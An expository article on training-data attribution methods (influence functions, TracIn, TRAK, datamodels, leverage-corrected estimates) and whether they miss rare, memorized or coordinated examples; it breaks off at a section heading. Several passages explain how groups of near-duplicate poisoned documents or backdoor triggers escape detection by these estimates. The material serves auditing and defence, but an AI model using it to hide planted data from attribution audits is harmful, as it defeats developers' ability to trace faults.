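# Do cheap estimates of training-data influence fail on rare examples?

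## What influence estimates compute and what counts as a rare example

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. People typically use it to find which few training examples, out of thousands or billions, caused a fault. For example, a language model may give instructions it should have refused, or a medical classifier may misjudge one sort of patient. The direct test is to delete a suspected example, retrain the model and see whether the fault goes away. This takes a full training run for each suspected example, so researchers have developed estimates that need far less computation.

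Faults like these often come from unusual data, such as an outlier, a memorized passage, or a few poisoned documents, which an attacker planted to change the model's behaviour. An approximation can be accurate for the average example but inaccurate for these.

### What removing an example does

Attributing a model's behaviour to its training data requires a number that measures the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the model's weights. The usual choice is the loss on a query, meaning the input and answer that someone wants explained. The loss is the penalty that training is designed to lower, and it is high when the model gives the answer little probability.

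The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the behaviour measure when one removes that example and retrains:

leave-one-out effect = (loss on the query after training without the example) − (loss on the query after training on everything)

A positive number means the example was helping. If the query is a harmful response, "helping" means making that response more likely. The group effect is the same difference for a set of examples removed together.

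Leave-one-out effects don't add up to the group effect. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, draw a small classification problem in which two neighbouring points hold the decision boundary in place. Removing either point hardly moves the boundary, because the other still holds it, but removing both swings it round. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore close to zero while the group effect is large. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the effect of a related group generally exceeds the sum of its members' effects. An attacker who plants a hundred near-identical documents creates the same situation.

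Measuring every leave-one-out effect in a set of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models. The measurements are also noisy, because training starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. K and Søgaard trained a small image classifier on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, measured leave-one-out effects on 200 test images, and then repeated the experiment from different starting weights. The two sets of effects had an average correlation of 0.043. Most images in such an easy task are interchangeable, so most of the true effects must be tiny, and noise will swamp them. A single example's effect should be easier to measure reliably if it is large, but nobody knows beforehand which examples have large effects.

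Averaging over many runs is the remedy, but it is slow because halving the error takes four times as many models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a measurement for GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one chosen example, for a total of 2,550 runs. The average also describes the example's effect across models trained this way, while the developer wants to know why one particular model misbehaves.

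### Estimates from gradients

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a tool from robust statistics and applied it to modern machine learning. Their idea is to turn down the example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount, and to calculate how far the best-fitting parameters move in response. The calculation has three ingredients:

- g, the gradient of the training example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of that example's push on the parameters;
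- H, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and so how firmly the data hold the parameters in place;
- q, the gradient of the query's loss, which gives the directions that matter to the query.

If the example's weight changes by a small amount ε, the parameters shift by −ε H⁻¹g. Deleting one example out of n amounts to setting ε to −1/n, and so

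leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The estimate divides the example's gradient by the curvature of the loss to approximate how the parameters would move, then calculates how much that movement would affect the query. This treats the loss surface as quadratic and moves to the new minimum in one step.

Two features of the formula should favour rare examples. Badly fitted examples have large gradients, so outliers score high. And if an example pushes the parameters in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary, H⁻¹ amplifies the push, because moving that way barely raises the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang showed this with hospital records, training a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not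 returned, so three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the influence function rated each of the four training children 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the "child" feature.

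So the method can find the four responsible examples among 20,000, at least in a model this simple. The derivation assumes a smooth, convex loss (one with a single valley) and parameters that sit at its minimum. Logistic regression meets those conditions, but deep networks don't. Where the loss curves downwards in some direction, it has no minimum, so Koh and Liang add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, which makes H safe to invert. With damping of 0.01, they tested a network of only 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging. Across the 100 examples with the largest estimates, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they retrained for 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

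Damping shrinks an influence estimate most in directions of low curvature. Inverting the damped Hessian multiplies each direction by 1/(curvature + damping). With damping of 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 keeps nearly its full multiplier, but a direction of curvature 0.0001 gets a multiplier of about 99 instead of 10,000. Directions that only a few examples affect tend to have low curvature, so damping shrinks the estimate most in the directions where a rare example has its effect.

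The computation is also heavy. Inverting H directly takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters, which is infeasible for any real network. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹q iteratively, using a number of operations proportional to n times p for each query. They left open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, because the method depends on the model not changing much.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leave the training set alone and follow the training run. Each time the optimizer takes a step on an example, the loss on the query goes up or down a little, and the method credits that change to the example. For a small step of size η the change is about η times the dot product of g and q. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version, TracIn, uses saved checkpoints (copies of the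 parameters from different points in training):

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η · (g · q)

TracIn gives a training example a high score if its updates repeatedly moved the parameters in a direction that reduced the loss on the query. It needs no Hessian and does not assume that training converged. However, it needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, and its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most large models use optimizers with momentum or adaptive step sizes. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps. This is good evidence that the approximation works for single steps, but weak evidence about what would happen without the example, because the score doesn't account for how the remaining data would compensate. This omission is an advantage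 with twin examples, because TracIn credits both, whereas a leave-one-out test would find that neither matters.

TracIn and influence functions both use the gradient of the loss, which contains a factor for how wrong the model currently is. For a classifier that gives the right answer a probability c, the factor is 1 − c, so an example that the model fits with 99.9% confidence has a factor of only 0.001. Both methods therefore make well-fitted examples look uninfluential, even if they shaped the model earlier in training. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty. TracIn can partly avoid it by including early checkpoints, from before the model had fitted the example. Influence functions can't, because they use only the final parameters.

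Large models have so many parameters that merely storing one gradient per example becomes a problem. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the best-known answer, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, set out its steps:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. Each example then becomes a vector, the gradient of the model's output on it.
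2. Multiply every vector by a random matrix that shrinks it to k numbers, with k typically in the tens of thousands. Such random projections roughly preserve dot products.
3. Compute the score φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(example) · (1 − c), where φ is the shrunken vector and Φ is the stack of all of them. The matrix ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian and is small enough to invert.
4. Average over several trained models, to smooth out the randomness of training.

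Computing a gradient for every example in each of those models takes the most computation. Two of the shortcuts matter for rare data. The unsimplified formula divides by one minus the example's leverage, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far an example pulls the fitted model towards itself. TRAK's developers dropped the division because it made little difference to their results. The division would barely change the score of an ordinary example with a leverage of 0.001, but it would multiply the score by ten at a leverage of 0.9.

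The other shortcut is the projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under its modelling assumptions, that shrinking from d dimensions to k can cut an example's influence on itself by a factor of order k/d, while the bound on its influence on unrelated points falls only with the square root of k/d. If k is too small, influential examples become hard to distinguish from the rest. Making k as large as the available compute allows is not a reliable fix, because in TRAK's own tests, accuracy at predicting the outputs of retrained models rose with k up to a point and then fell. Deng and colleagues conclude that after so many shortcuts, it is unclear whether the scores still approximate leave-one-out effects or track something else.

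### Estimates from many retrained models, or from none

A datamodel takes the opposite approach and spends computation freely. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks, each on a random subset of the data, and recorded how every network did on a given query. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the result from the list of examples each network had seen:

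predicted output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is 1 if example i was in the training subset and 0 if it was not

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets. At their quoted speed, this takes a machine with eight graphics processors about a week, which is possible only because each network trains in 17 seconds. On fresh random subsets, the datamodel's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of the networks. Like an average over seeds, a datamodel describes the training procedure rather than any single model.

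Its linearity matters for small groups. Suppose that a network gets a query right as long as at least one of two twin examples is in its training set. Each twin then matters only when the other is missing, which happens in about half of the half-size subsets, so each gets a weight of about 0.5. The weights sum to 1, which is the correct effect of removing both. With ten copies, removing one matters only if the other nine are also missing, which happens in one of 512 subsets. Each copy gets a weight of about 0.002, so the ten weights sum to about 0.02, while the true effect of removing all ten is 1. Ilyas and colleagues also add a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero, which would probably set all ten to zero.

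Representation similarity scores how alike the model's internal activations are for a training example and a query, usually by the angle between the two activation vectors at some layer. It requires no retraining or gradients, only one forward pass per example, and the stored vectors can be reused for every later query. The score doesn't take training into account, so the method can score a document that was never in the training set in the same way as one that was.

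K and Søgaard tested a score based on last-layer similarity and two that directly compare the gradients of the example and the query. These three methods were the least sensitive to random seeds and similar factors, but they were also the worst at detecting poisoned examples, so a score's repeatability does not show that it measures the right thing.

### Kinds of rare example

"Rare" covers at least four different properties, and an example can have one without the others.

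A data point has high leverage when its inputs are far from those of the other points. In a regression of price on size, for example, a single mansion in a data set of small flats has high leverage because no other point constrains the line at that size. But removing the mansion would barely change the line if its price is close to what the flats alone would predict.

An example's memorization score is how much more likely a model is to get it right when the example was in its training set than when it was not. A score near 0 means that the model can learn the same thing from the other data, and a score near 1 means that it must have memorized the example. An ordinary photograph of a dog labeled "fish" has an unremarkable position, but no other data would lead a model to that label.

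A small coordinated group of examples is rare as a share of the data, but each member has many others like it. If fifty poisoned documents all teach the same response, each can have a memorization score of zero, because the other 49 are enough to teach it. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that in large models single examples have a large influence only in the tails of the data, and that most predictions depend on several examples acting together. A coordinated group is in the tail, but its members also act together, so leave-one-out effects are a poor guide to its influence.

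Finally, the behaviour itself may be rare. A backdoor is a behaviour planted through training data that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. A behaviour measure that averages over ordinary prompts will miss it, whichever estimator is used. Rare behaviour can also have common causes. For example, a model can fail on one prompt in a million because of a pattern it learned from a tenth of its data.

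### Ways for an estimate to fail

An estimate can get the size of an effect wrong. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss function has a sharp corner, and found that they considerably overestimated the effects of removing training examples until the corner was smoothed. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that adding up influence-function scores over a related group tends to understate the group's true effect, but still puts groups in roughly the right order. That error matters little to someone deciding which data to inspect, but it could badly mislead someone who needs to know whether deleting the group would fix a fault in the model.

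Ranking examples wrongly is a separate failure. Researchers usually check for it with a rank correlation. They compare estimated effects with measured ones or, in the linear datamodeling score, predicted outputs with the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets. Both checks mostly reflect ordinary examples. The 50 examples in the GPT-2 experiment were drawn at random, which is fair to the method but very unlikely to include a poisoned document.

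An estimator can rank training examples almost perfectly and still miss the few responsible for a model's behavior. Suppose ten of 50,000 examples are responsible, and an estimator puts those ten at the very bottom instead of the top but orders the rest correctly. Its rank correlation with the truth is still 0.999, even though it is useless for finding those ten examples.

To measure this kind of failure, researchers plant examples they know to be responsible for a model's behavior, and often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in the ranked list, precision is the share of examples so far that were planted, and recall is the share of planted examples found so far. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of planted examples in the data, here 0.0002. An AUPRC of 0.1 would therefore be poor in absolute terms but 500 times better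 than chance.

A method can find the training examples responsible for a behavior without correctly estimating how much each one contributed, or even measuring causes at all. A similarity score may pick out every poisoned document only because they all contain the trigger phrase, and it would also pick out a harmless document that quotes the phrase. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) separates benchmarks that check whether a method predicts the outputs of retrained models from those that check whether it ranks known supporting examples first.

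## An outlier in a regression, where the error is known exactly

In linear regression, the error of an influence function has an exact formula. The loss is quadratic with a single minimum, as the method assumes, and training involves no randomness, so any error comes from the approximation. This error is very small for ordinary points but can be very large for an outlier.

### Removing one point

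Take a straight line through the origin with slope b. Least squares chooses b = Sxy / Sxx, where Sxy is the sum of x·y over the training points and Sxx is the sum of x². Deleting a point (x, y) subtracts x·y from Sxy and x² from Sxx. Since Sxy = b·Sxx, the slope changes by

(Sxy − x·y) / (Sxx − x²) − b = −x·(y − b·x) / (Sxx − x²) = −x·e / (Sxx − x²)

where e = y − b·x is the point's residual, its vertical distance from the line. The influence function instead divides the gradient of the point's loss, −x·e, by the curvature of the whole training loss, Sxx (taking the loss as half the squared error):

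estimated change = −x·e / Sxx

The two expressions differ only in the curvature. The true effect depends on the curvature of the data that remain, while the estimate still includes the deleted point's own curvature. That point's share of the total is its leverage, h = x²/Sxx, and so

true change = estimated change / (1 − h)

The same relation holds with any number of inputs, and TRAK leaves out the division in it. Statisticians have known the relation since the 1970s, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that machine-learning researchers had come to treat influence functions as accurate for linear models.

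When the line is fitted without the point, the point's distance from it is e/(1 − h). Including the point moves the line closer and reduces that distance to e. The gradient is proportional to the residual, so a gradient taken after training reflects only the remaining distance, not the part that fitting the point removed. The low-loss penalty in neural networks has a similar origin.

In one example, a regression line through the origin is fitted to nine points at x = 1, y = 0 and an outlier at x = 9, y = 9. The sum of x² is 90 and the sum of xy is 81, so the slope is 0.9. The outlier's leverage is 81/90 = 0.9. The line passes 0.9 below the outlier, whereas a line fitted to only the other nine points would be flat and pass 9 below it. The influence function uses the smaller gap, so it estimates that removing the outlier would change the slope by −9 × 0.9 / 90 = −0.09, when the true change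 is −0.9, ten times as large.

For each of the nine ordinary points, the leverage is 1/90, and the estimate of +0.010 is within about 1% of the truth. The only bad estimate is for the outlier, the point that determines the slope. The outlier still ranks first, because its estimate of 0.09 is the largest, but it appears to matter nine times as much as an ordinary point when it actually matters 89 times as much.

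Leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. In a regression with ten parameters and a million examples, the correction is negligible for almost every point, but a rare point can still have a leverage near 1.

The ranking can also fail with more parameters. Hu and colleagues prove this by taking data that a linear model fits perfectly and shifting the labels of two points, the second by p times as much as the first. They measure behaviour as the prediction at a weighted average of those two points, which ensures that removing any other point cannot raise it. Suppose the first point has the higher leverage, h₁ against h₂. As p varies, the second point's influence estimate goes from far below the first point's to far above it. When the second estimate is between 1 and (1 − h₂)/(1 − h₁) times the first,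 the influence function ranks the second point on top, although removing the first has the larger effect.

The theorem guarantees that such cases exist, and the width of that range gives some idea of how easily they arise. With leverages of 0.02 and 0.01, the order flips only if the two estimates are within about 1% of each other. With leverages of 0.9 and 0.1, it flips whenever the estimate for the lower-leverage point is between one and nine times the other.

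Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They drew 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1, added one point at x = y = 1,000,000, and fitted a line with an intercept. Removing the outlier changed the slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. But when they used the influence function to find the one point whose removal would lower the slope most, it selected one of the 1,000 ordinary points instead of the outlier.

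This happens because the outlier's leverage is about a billionth short of 1, so the formula turns a true change of −2 into an estimate of about two billionths. About a fifth of the ordinary points get larger estimates. Huang and colleagues also prove that an outlier's influence estimate falls to zero in the limit as the outlier moves further away, while other points' estimates need not.

Not every outlier causes this failure. In a set of about 130 sparrow measurements, deleting a single bird reversed the sign of a coefficient, and the influence function identified that bird. When the data have few dimensions, a scatter plot or a list of leverages would also reveal the problem immediately.

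### Removing several points at once

Dividing by 1 − h makes the estimate exact for one point, but not for a group. With two points at x = 1, y = 0 and two identical points at x = 3, y = 3, the slope is again 0.9, and each copy at x = 3 has a leverage of 9/20, or 0.45. Removing one copy changes the slope by only −0.08, because the other keeps the line nearly where it was. Removing both changes it by −0.9. The two exact leave-one-out effects add up to −0.16, less than a fifth of the group effect, and the two influence estimates add up to −0.09.

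Hu and colleagues derive the general ratio for c copies of a point, each with leverage h:

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one copy) = c·(1 − h) / (1 − c·h)

For the two copies above, the ratio is 2 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 11. The ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage, c·h, approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero.

The effect of removing a larger group is even harder to estimate from the effects of its members. If a hundred copies share a combined leverage of 0.9, each has a leverage of 0.009. Correcting each estimate by its own leverage changes it by less than 1%, but the sum is still about ten times too small because the correction should use the leverage of the whole group. Near copies cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues prove that as two points with the same x but slightly different y move farther out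 together, the sum of their leave-one-out effects goes to zero, whatever the effect of removing both.

For an arbitrary group, 1 − h becomes a matrix whose entries include the cross-leverages, which measure how strongly one point's label moves the fitted value at another. For a pair, the denominator of the exact formula is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) − h₁₂², where h₁₂ is the cross-leverage. When the two points are alike, h₁₂ is large, so the denominator is small and the group effect grows. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. For the two copies at x = 3, the denominator is 0.55² − 0.45² = 0.1.

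For clusters, Hu and colleagues recommend adding a second-order term to the influence function. This captures some of the amplification, but the improvement is modest when the combined leverage is high. For the two copies, the exact answer is the influence estimate multiplied by 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which adds up to 10. Keeping only the first two terms multiplies the estimate by 1.9, which gives −0.17, while the exact answer is −0.9.

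Deleting a group of points can also have less effect than the points' individual effects suggest. For example, a line with an intercept fitted to (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 6) has a height of 1 at x = 0, which is the behaviour measure here. Deleting the leftmost point lowers the height by 0.4, and deleting the rightmost lowers it by 1.1. Deleting both lowers it by only 1.0, less than deleting the rightmost alone. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation.

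The rightmost point raises the right end of the line, and the left end dips below the leftmost point, which therefore pulls the line up. Without the rightmost point, the line flattens and passes above the leftmost point, which then pulls it down. The leftmost point's effect changes sign depending on which other data are present, so no single score can describe it. Hu and colleagues question the linear datamodeling score for the same reason, because it assumes that effects add up.

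### Searching for the most influential set

Someone tracing a fault usually has no suspected group to test and must search for one. Most influential subset selection is the problem of finding the set of at most k training examples whose removal would change the behaviour measure most. Such a set can be tiny. Huang and colleagues cite a trial of small loans in which deleting 15 of over 16,500 households made the result statistically significant in the opposite direction. Trying every set of 16 households at one second per analysis would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

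The usual shortcut is to score every example once and take the k highest. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail through amplification or cancellation, even if the scores are exact leave-one-out effects. They then study an adaptive greedy method, which Kuschnig and colleagues proposed in 2021. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every score, and repeats.

Refitting after each removal reveals the influence of a point that has a copy. In the example with two points at x = 3, removing the first copy raises the second's leverage from 0.45 to 0.82, and the effect of removing the second grows from −0.08 to −0.82. Refitting also helps with cancellation. On the five see-saw points, scoring once selects the rightmost and leftmost points, and removing them lowers the line by 1.0. The adaptive method removes the rightmost point and refits. The leftmost is then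 no longer worth removing, so the method removes (−1, 0) instead and lowers the line by 1.2.

However, the best pair is the leftmost point and (−1, 0), whose removal lowers the line by 2.0. The adaptive method misses this pair because it removes the rightmost point first and never puts a point back. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their two-shifted-labels setting, the method finds the best pair under cancellation if the most influential single point belongs to that pair. They also note that it fails under amplification if some point outside the influential cluster has a larger effect by itself, since the method then removes that point first.

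In experiments, the adaptive method still did better than one-pass scoring. Hu and colleagues compared the two on a linear regression for the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on handwritten digits. In all three, at every set size, the adaptive method chose sets with a larger average effect and did better on more of the test points. For the neural network, they averaged over five models and used approximate scores to reduce computation.

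Huang and colleagues tested whether each method could find a small set of points whose removal reverses the sign of a slope. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a line of slope −1, and a distant cluster of ten more raised the overall slope to 0.52. Selecting points by influence functions or by exact leave-one-out effects gave a mixture of ordinary and distant points, and removing them left the slope positive. The adaptive method found all ten distant points. Results were similar on gene-expression data from 65,539 mouse cells. The adaptive method found 172 cells whose deletion reverses the slope, while the one-pass methods failed even when allowed to delete 656.

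The adaptive method using exact effects passed every test that Huang and colleagues ran on realistic data. But they also found adversarial arrangements of data that make greedy searches fail. This is a concern for poisoned data because an attacker can choose the arrangement.

The adaptive method is also much slower than influence functions. On 75,000 points with 50 inputs, it took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence functions. That is practical for a regression, but for a language model, removing a hundred documents one at a time would mean retraining the model a hundred times or relying on an approximation at every step.

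### Newton steps and rescaled influence functions

For models other than least squares, the removal effect has no exact formula, but a Newton-step estimate comes close. It starts from the trained parameters and takes one step of Newton's method on the loss of the remaining data. The calculation is the same as for an influence function, except that it uses the curvature of the loss without the removed examples. In least squares, one step reaches the new minimum exactly, with no separate correction for duplicates or cancellation. In other models, the error comes only from changes in curvature between the trained parameters and the new minimum.

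Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared influence functions and the Newton step in logistic regression. For each of five data sets, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. Influence functions usually underestimated the effect, often by a lot, but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The Newton step was close to the true effect on most of the data they tried. Group size probably explains some of the high correlation, since sizes varied a hundredfold and larger groups tend to have both larger estimates and larger effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples and asked why the estimates worked so well on real data sets.

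*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers an explanation based on leverage. If all examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates their influence by a similar factor, which leaves the ranking intact. This explanation also implies that the ranking is least reliable for examples whose leverage is unlike the rest.

The trouble with Newton steps is that every candidate group needs its own inverse curvature matrix. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore compute a Newton step for removing each example alone and add up the results for a group. In linear and logistic regression, this rescaled influence function is simply the ordinary estimate divided by 1 − h. They tested it with logistic regressions on these data sets:

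| Data set | Task | Inputs | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | artificial or natural sounds | 512 | 1,600 |
| CatDog | photographs of cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| AutoTruck | photographs of cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| DogFish | photographs of dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 |
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 |

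The Enron inputs are word counts, while the other data sets use the activations of a fixed, previously trained network, so their regressions resemble retraining only a network's last layer. On the first five data sets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, choosing them at random, by similarity or by high estimated influence. They compared predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the training set, including the removed examples.

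The rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects and to the Newton steps almost everywhere, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On CatDog, ordinary influence functions ranked the groups in the wrong order, because how much they underestimated an effect depended on how the group was chosen. The rescaled estimates were noticeably less accurate on ESC-50.

Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the number of examples on IMDB. The ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when there were many more examples than inputs. As the number of examples fell, the ordinary estimates became less accurate, while the rescaled ones mostly stayed accurate. On DogFish they varied the regularization, a penalty on large parameters. Ordinary influence functions became accurate only under a strong penalty, which adds curvature in every direction and so lowers every example's leverage.

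Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) independently derived the same correction in *Newfluence*. They prove that, for a class of regularized convex models with normally distributed inputs, the influence function approaches 1 − h times the true effect as the numbers of examples and parameters grow in proportion. In their simulations, each with twice as many parameters as examples, weak regularization gave an average leverage of about 0.69, so the typical estimate was less than a third of the true effect. The ranking was still fairly good, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between two orderings) of 0.88, against 1.00 for the corrected estimate. But random inputs all have similar leverage, so this result is little evidence of how an outlier would rank.

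The experiment closest to a rare example used the car and truck photographs. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image of a car to the training set with the label "truck" and trained the model. They then compared the estimated and actual effects of removing the mislabelled image on the model's output for that same image, and repeated this with other images. The rescaled estimates were close to the truth, and the ordinary estimates were too small. The correction therefore recovers the size of a single poisoned example's effect when the investigator already knows which example to check. The experiment did not test whether the example would come first in a search through all 9,600, or what would happen with several copies. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure defence against poisoning.

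### What the correction assumes

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step. It rests on four assumptions:

- every example's loss is convex;
- no example has too large a gradient or supplies too much of the curvature in any direction, which keeps leverages away from 1;
- different examples overlap little, so that cross-leverages are small;
- no single example's curvature overlaps too much with the gradient of the behaviour measure.

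The theorem applies only when the number of examples removed is at most 1/(2δC), where δ is the largest cross-leverage and C is the largest value of 1/(1 − h). Within that limit, the bound on the gap grows with the square of the number removed. The limit is high for random data. For the two copies at x = 3, δ is 0.45 and C is 1.8, so the limit is 0.6 of an example and the theorem does not cover removing the pair. The rescaled estimate for the pair is −0.16, as before, while the true effect is −0.9. Coordinated data violate the assumption that makes the method accurate for groups.

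In a follow-up, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analyse logistic regression with n examples, d normally distributed inputs and k removed examples, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. For randomly chosen groups, the Newton step's error scales as kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), so Newton steps have the greatest advantage for small groups in models with many inputs. They also prove that rescaled estimates are nearly as accurate as Newton steps even for the worst possible choice of group. This does not remove the earlier limitation, because the result covers the worst group within random data, which contains no planted near-duplicates.

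They add a second correction, multiplying the whole estimate by n/(n − k) to account for the smaller data set. This improved accuracy for large random removals, but if only 100 of 100,000 documents were removed, it would change the estimate by just 0.1%.

The leverage correction takes little computation in generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, because each prediction depends on the inputs through a single weighted sum. Each example therefore adds curvature in only one direction, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of the curvature matrix without that example from the inverse already computed. In logistic regression, the leverage is c(1 − c)·xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the example's input vector, c is the predicted probability, and H is the curvature matrix of the total loss. Computing it takes one extra matrix-vector product per example.

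In a large network, one document can add curvature in thousands of directions, because it contains many words and the model assigns probabilities to many possible next words. Its leverage is then a matrix rather than a number. In their follow-up paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the rescaling as efficient for networks built from piecewise linear units too, but they tested it only on logistic regression. The rescaling would still require the inverse curvature of the full model, which developers of large models can only approximate.

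Damping makes the leverage-corrected estimate less accurate if the model was trained without a matching penalty. In the first example of this section, the total curvature is 90, but only 9 of it comes from the ordinary points. Adding damping of 9, a tenth of the total curvature, changes the estimate to −8.1/(9 + 9) = −0.45, half the true effect. Damping of 90 shrinks it to −0.08, which is no better than making no correction.

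The theory is also weaker for networks. When the loss has many local minima, Rubinstein and Hopkins can prove, under suitable local conditions, that one of them lies near the Newton step, but retraining may end up in a different one.

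## Memorized images, measured by training thousands of models

No formula gives the exact effect of removing an example from a deep network's training set, so measuring it requires retraining. Some of the best measurements come from research into why image classifiers memorize rare examples.

### Why accurate classifiers memorize

Image classifiers often fit nearly all of their training images, including the mislabelled ones, yet get many test images wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a reason why fitting the training set this closely may be the best strategy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few are common, and a "long tail" of others are rare. The learner can't reliably label images from a subpopulation until it has trained on an example from it.

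Suppose a training set of n images contains exactly one image from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, memorizing the label also helps with future images of the same sort and lowers the test error by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the label is almost useless. A single example doesn't reveal which is the case, so a learner that refuses to memorize oddities will lose the useful ones too. Feldman proves that, without label noise,

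expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training set. In his numerical example, there are 50,000 images and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the images are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these lone images does about 7 percentage points worse.

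A similar argument applies to wrong labels. If a typical image has the wrong label, many similar images have the right one, so the learner can ignore the wrong label. If an image is unlike any other in the training set, the learner has no similar images to compare it with, so it should memorize the image's label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other.

The argument assumes that the learner has no other way to tell useful unusual examples from errors. *APEX* (2026) cites work by D'souza and colleagues which found that networks learn atypical but valid examples differently from noisy ones, so tracking how examples are learned during training may partly distinguish them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorization may be harmful when many labels are wrong.

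Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, penalized networks for storing features specific to single images. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes). On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the penalized network could no longer predict the rare classes correctly. Memorization therefore seems to help when examples are scarce, as Feldman's theory predicts, but can hurt when they are plentiful.

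### Estimating every effect from the same networks

A training image's influence on a test image is defined like its memorization score, except that it compares the networks' accuracy on the test image. Measuring either one directly to within 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per training image, or 5 million runs for CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by using every network to estimate every effect:

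1. Draw a random 70% of the training images.
2. Train a network on them and record which training and test images it classifies correctly.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2,000 times for ImageNet.
4. For each training image, compare the networks that saw it with those that did not. The difference in their accuracy on that image estimates its memorization score, and the difference on a test image estimates its influence there.

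Of the 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given image and about 1,200 were not. At the speeds Feldman and Zhang quote, training the ImageNet networks alone still took roughly 90 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors.

They also prove a bound on the error. If t is the number of networks and p is the smaller of the shares that did and did not see an image (here 0.3), then

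mean squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + ½e^(−pt/16)

For 4,000 networks, this is 1/1,200 + 1/2,800, or about 0.0012, since the last term is negligible. The standard error is the square root of this, at most about 0.035. For 2,000 networks, the standard error is at most about 0.049.

### Screening millions of pairs

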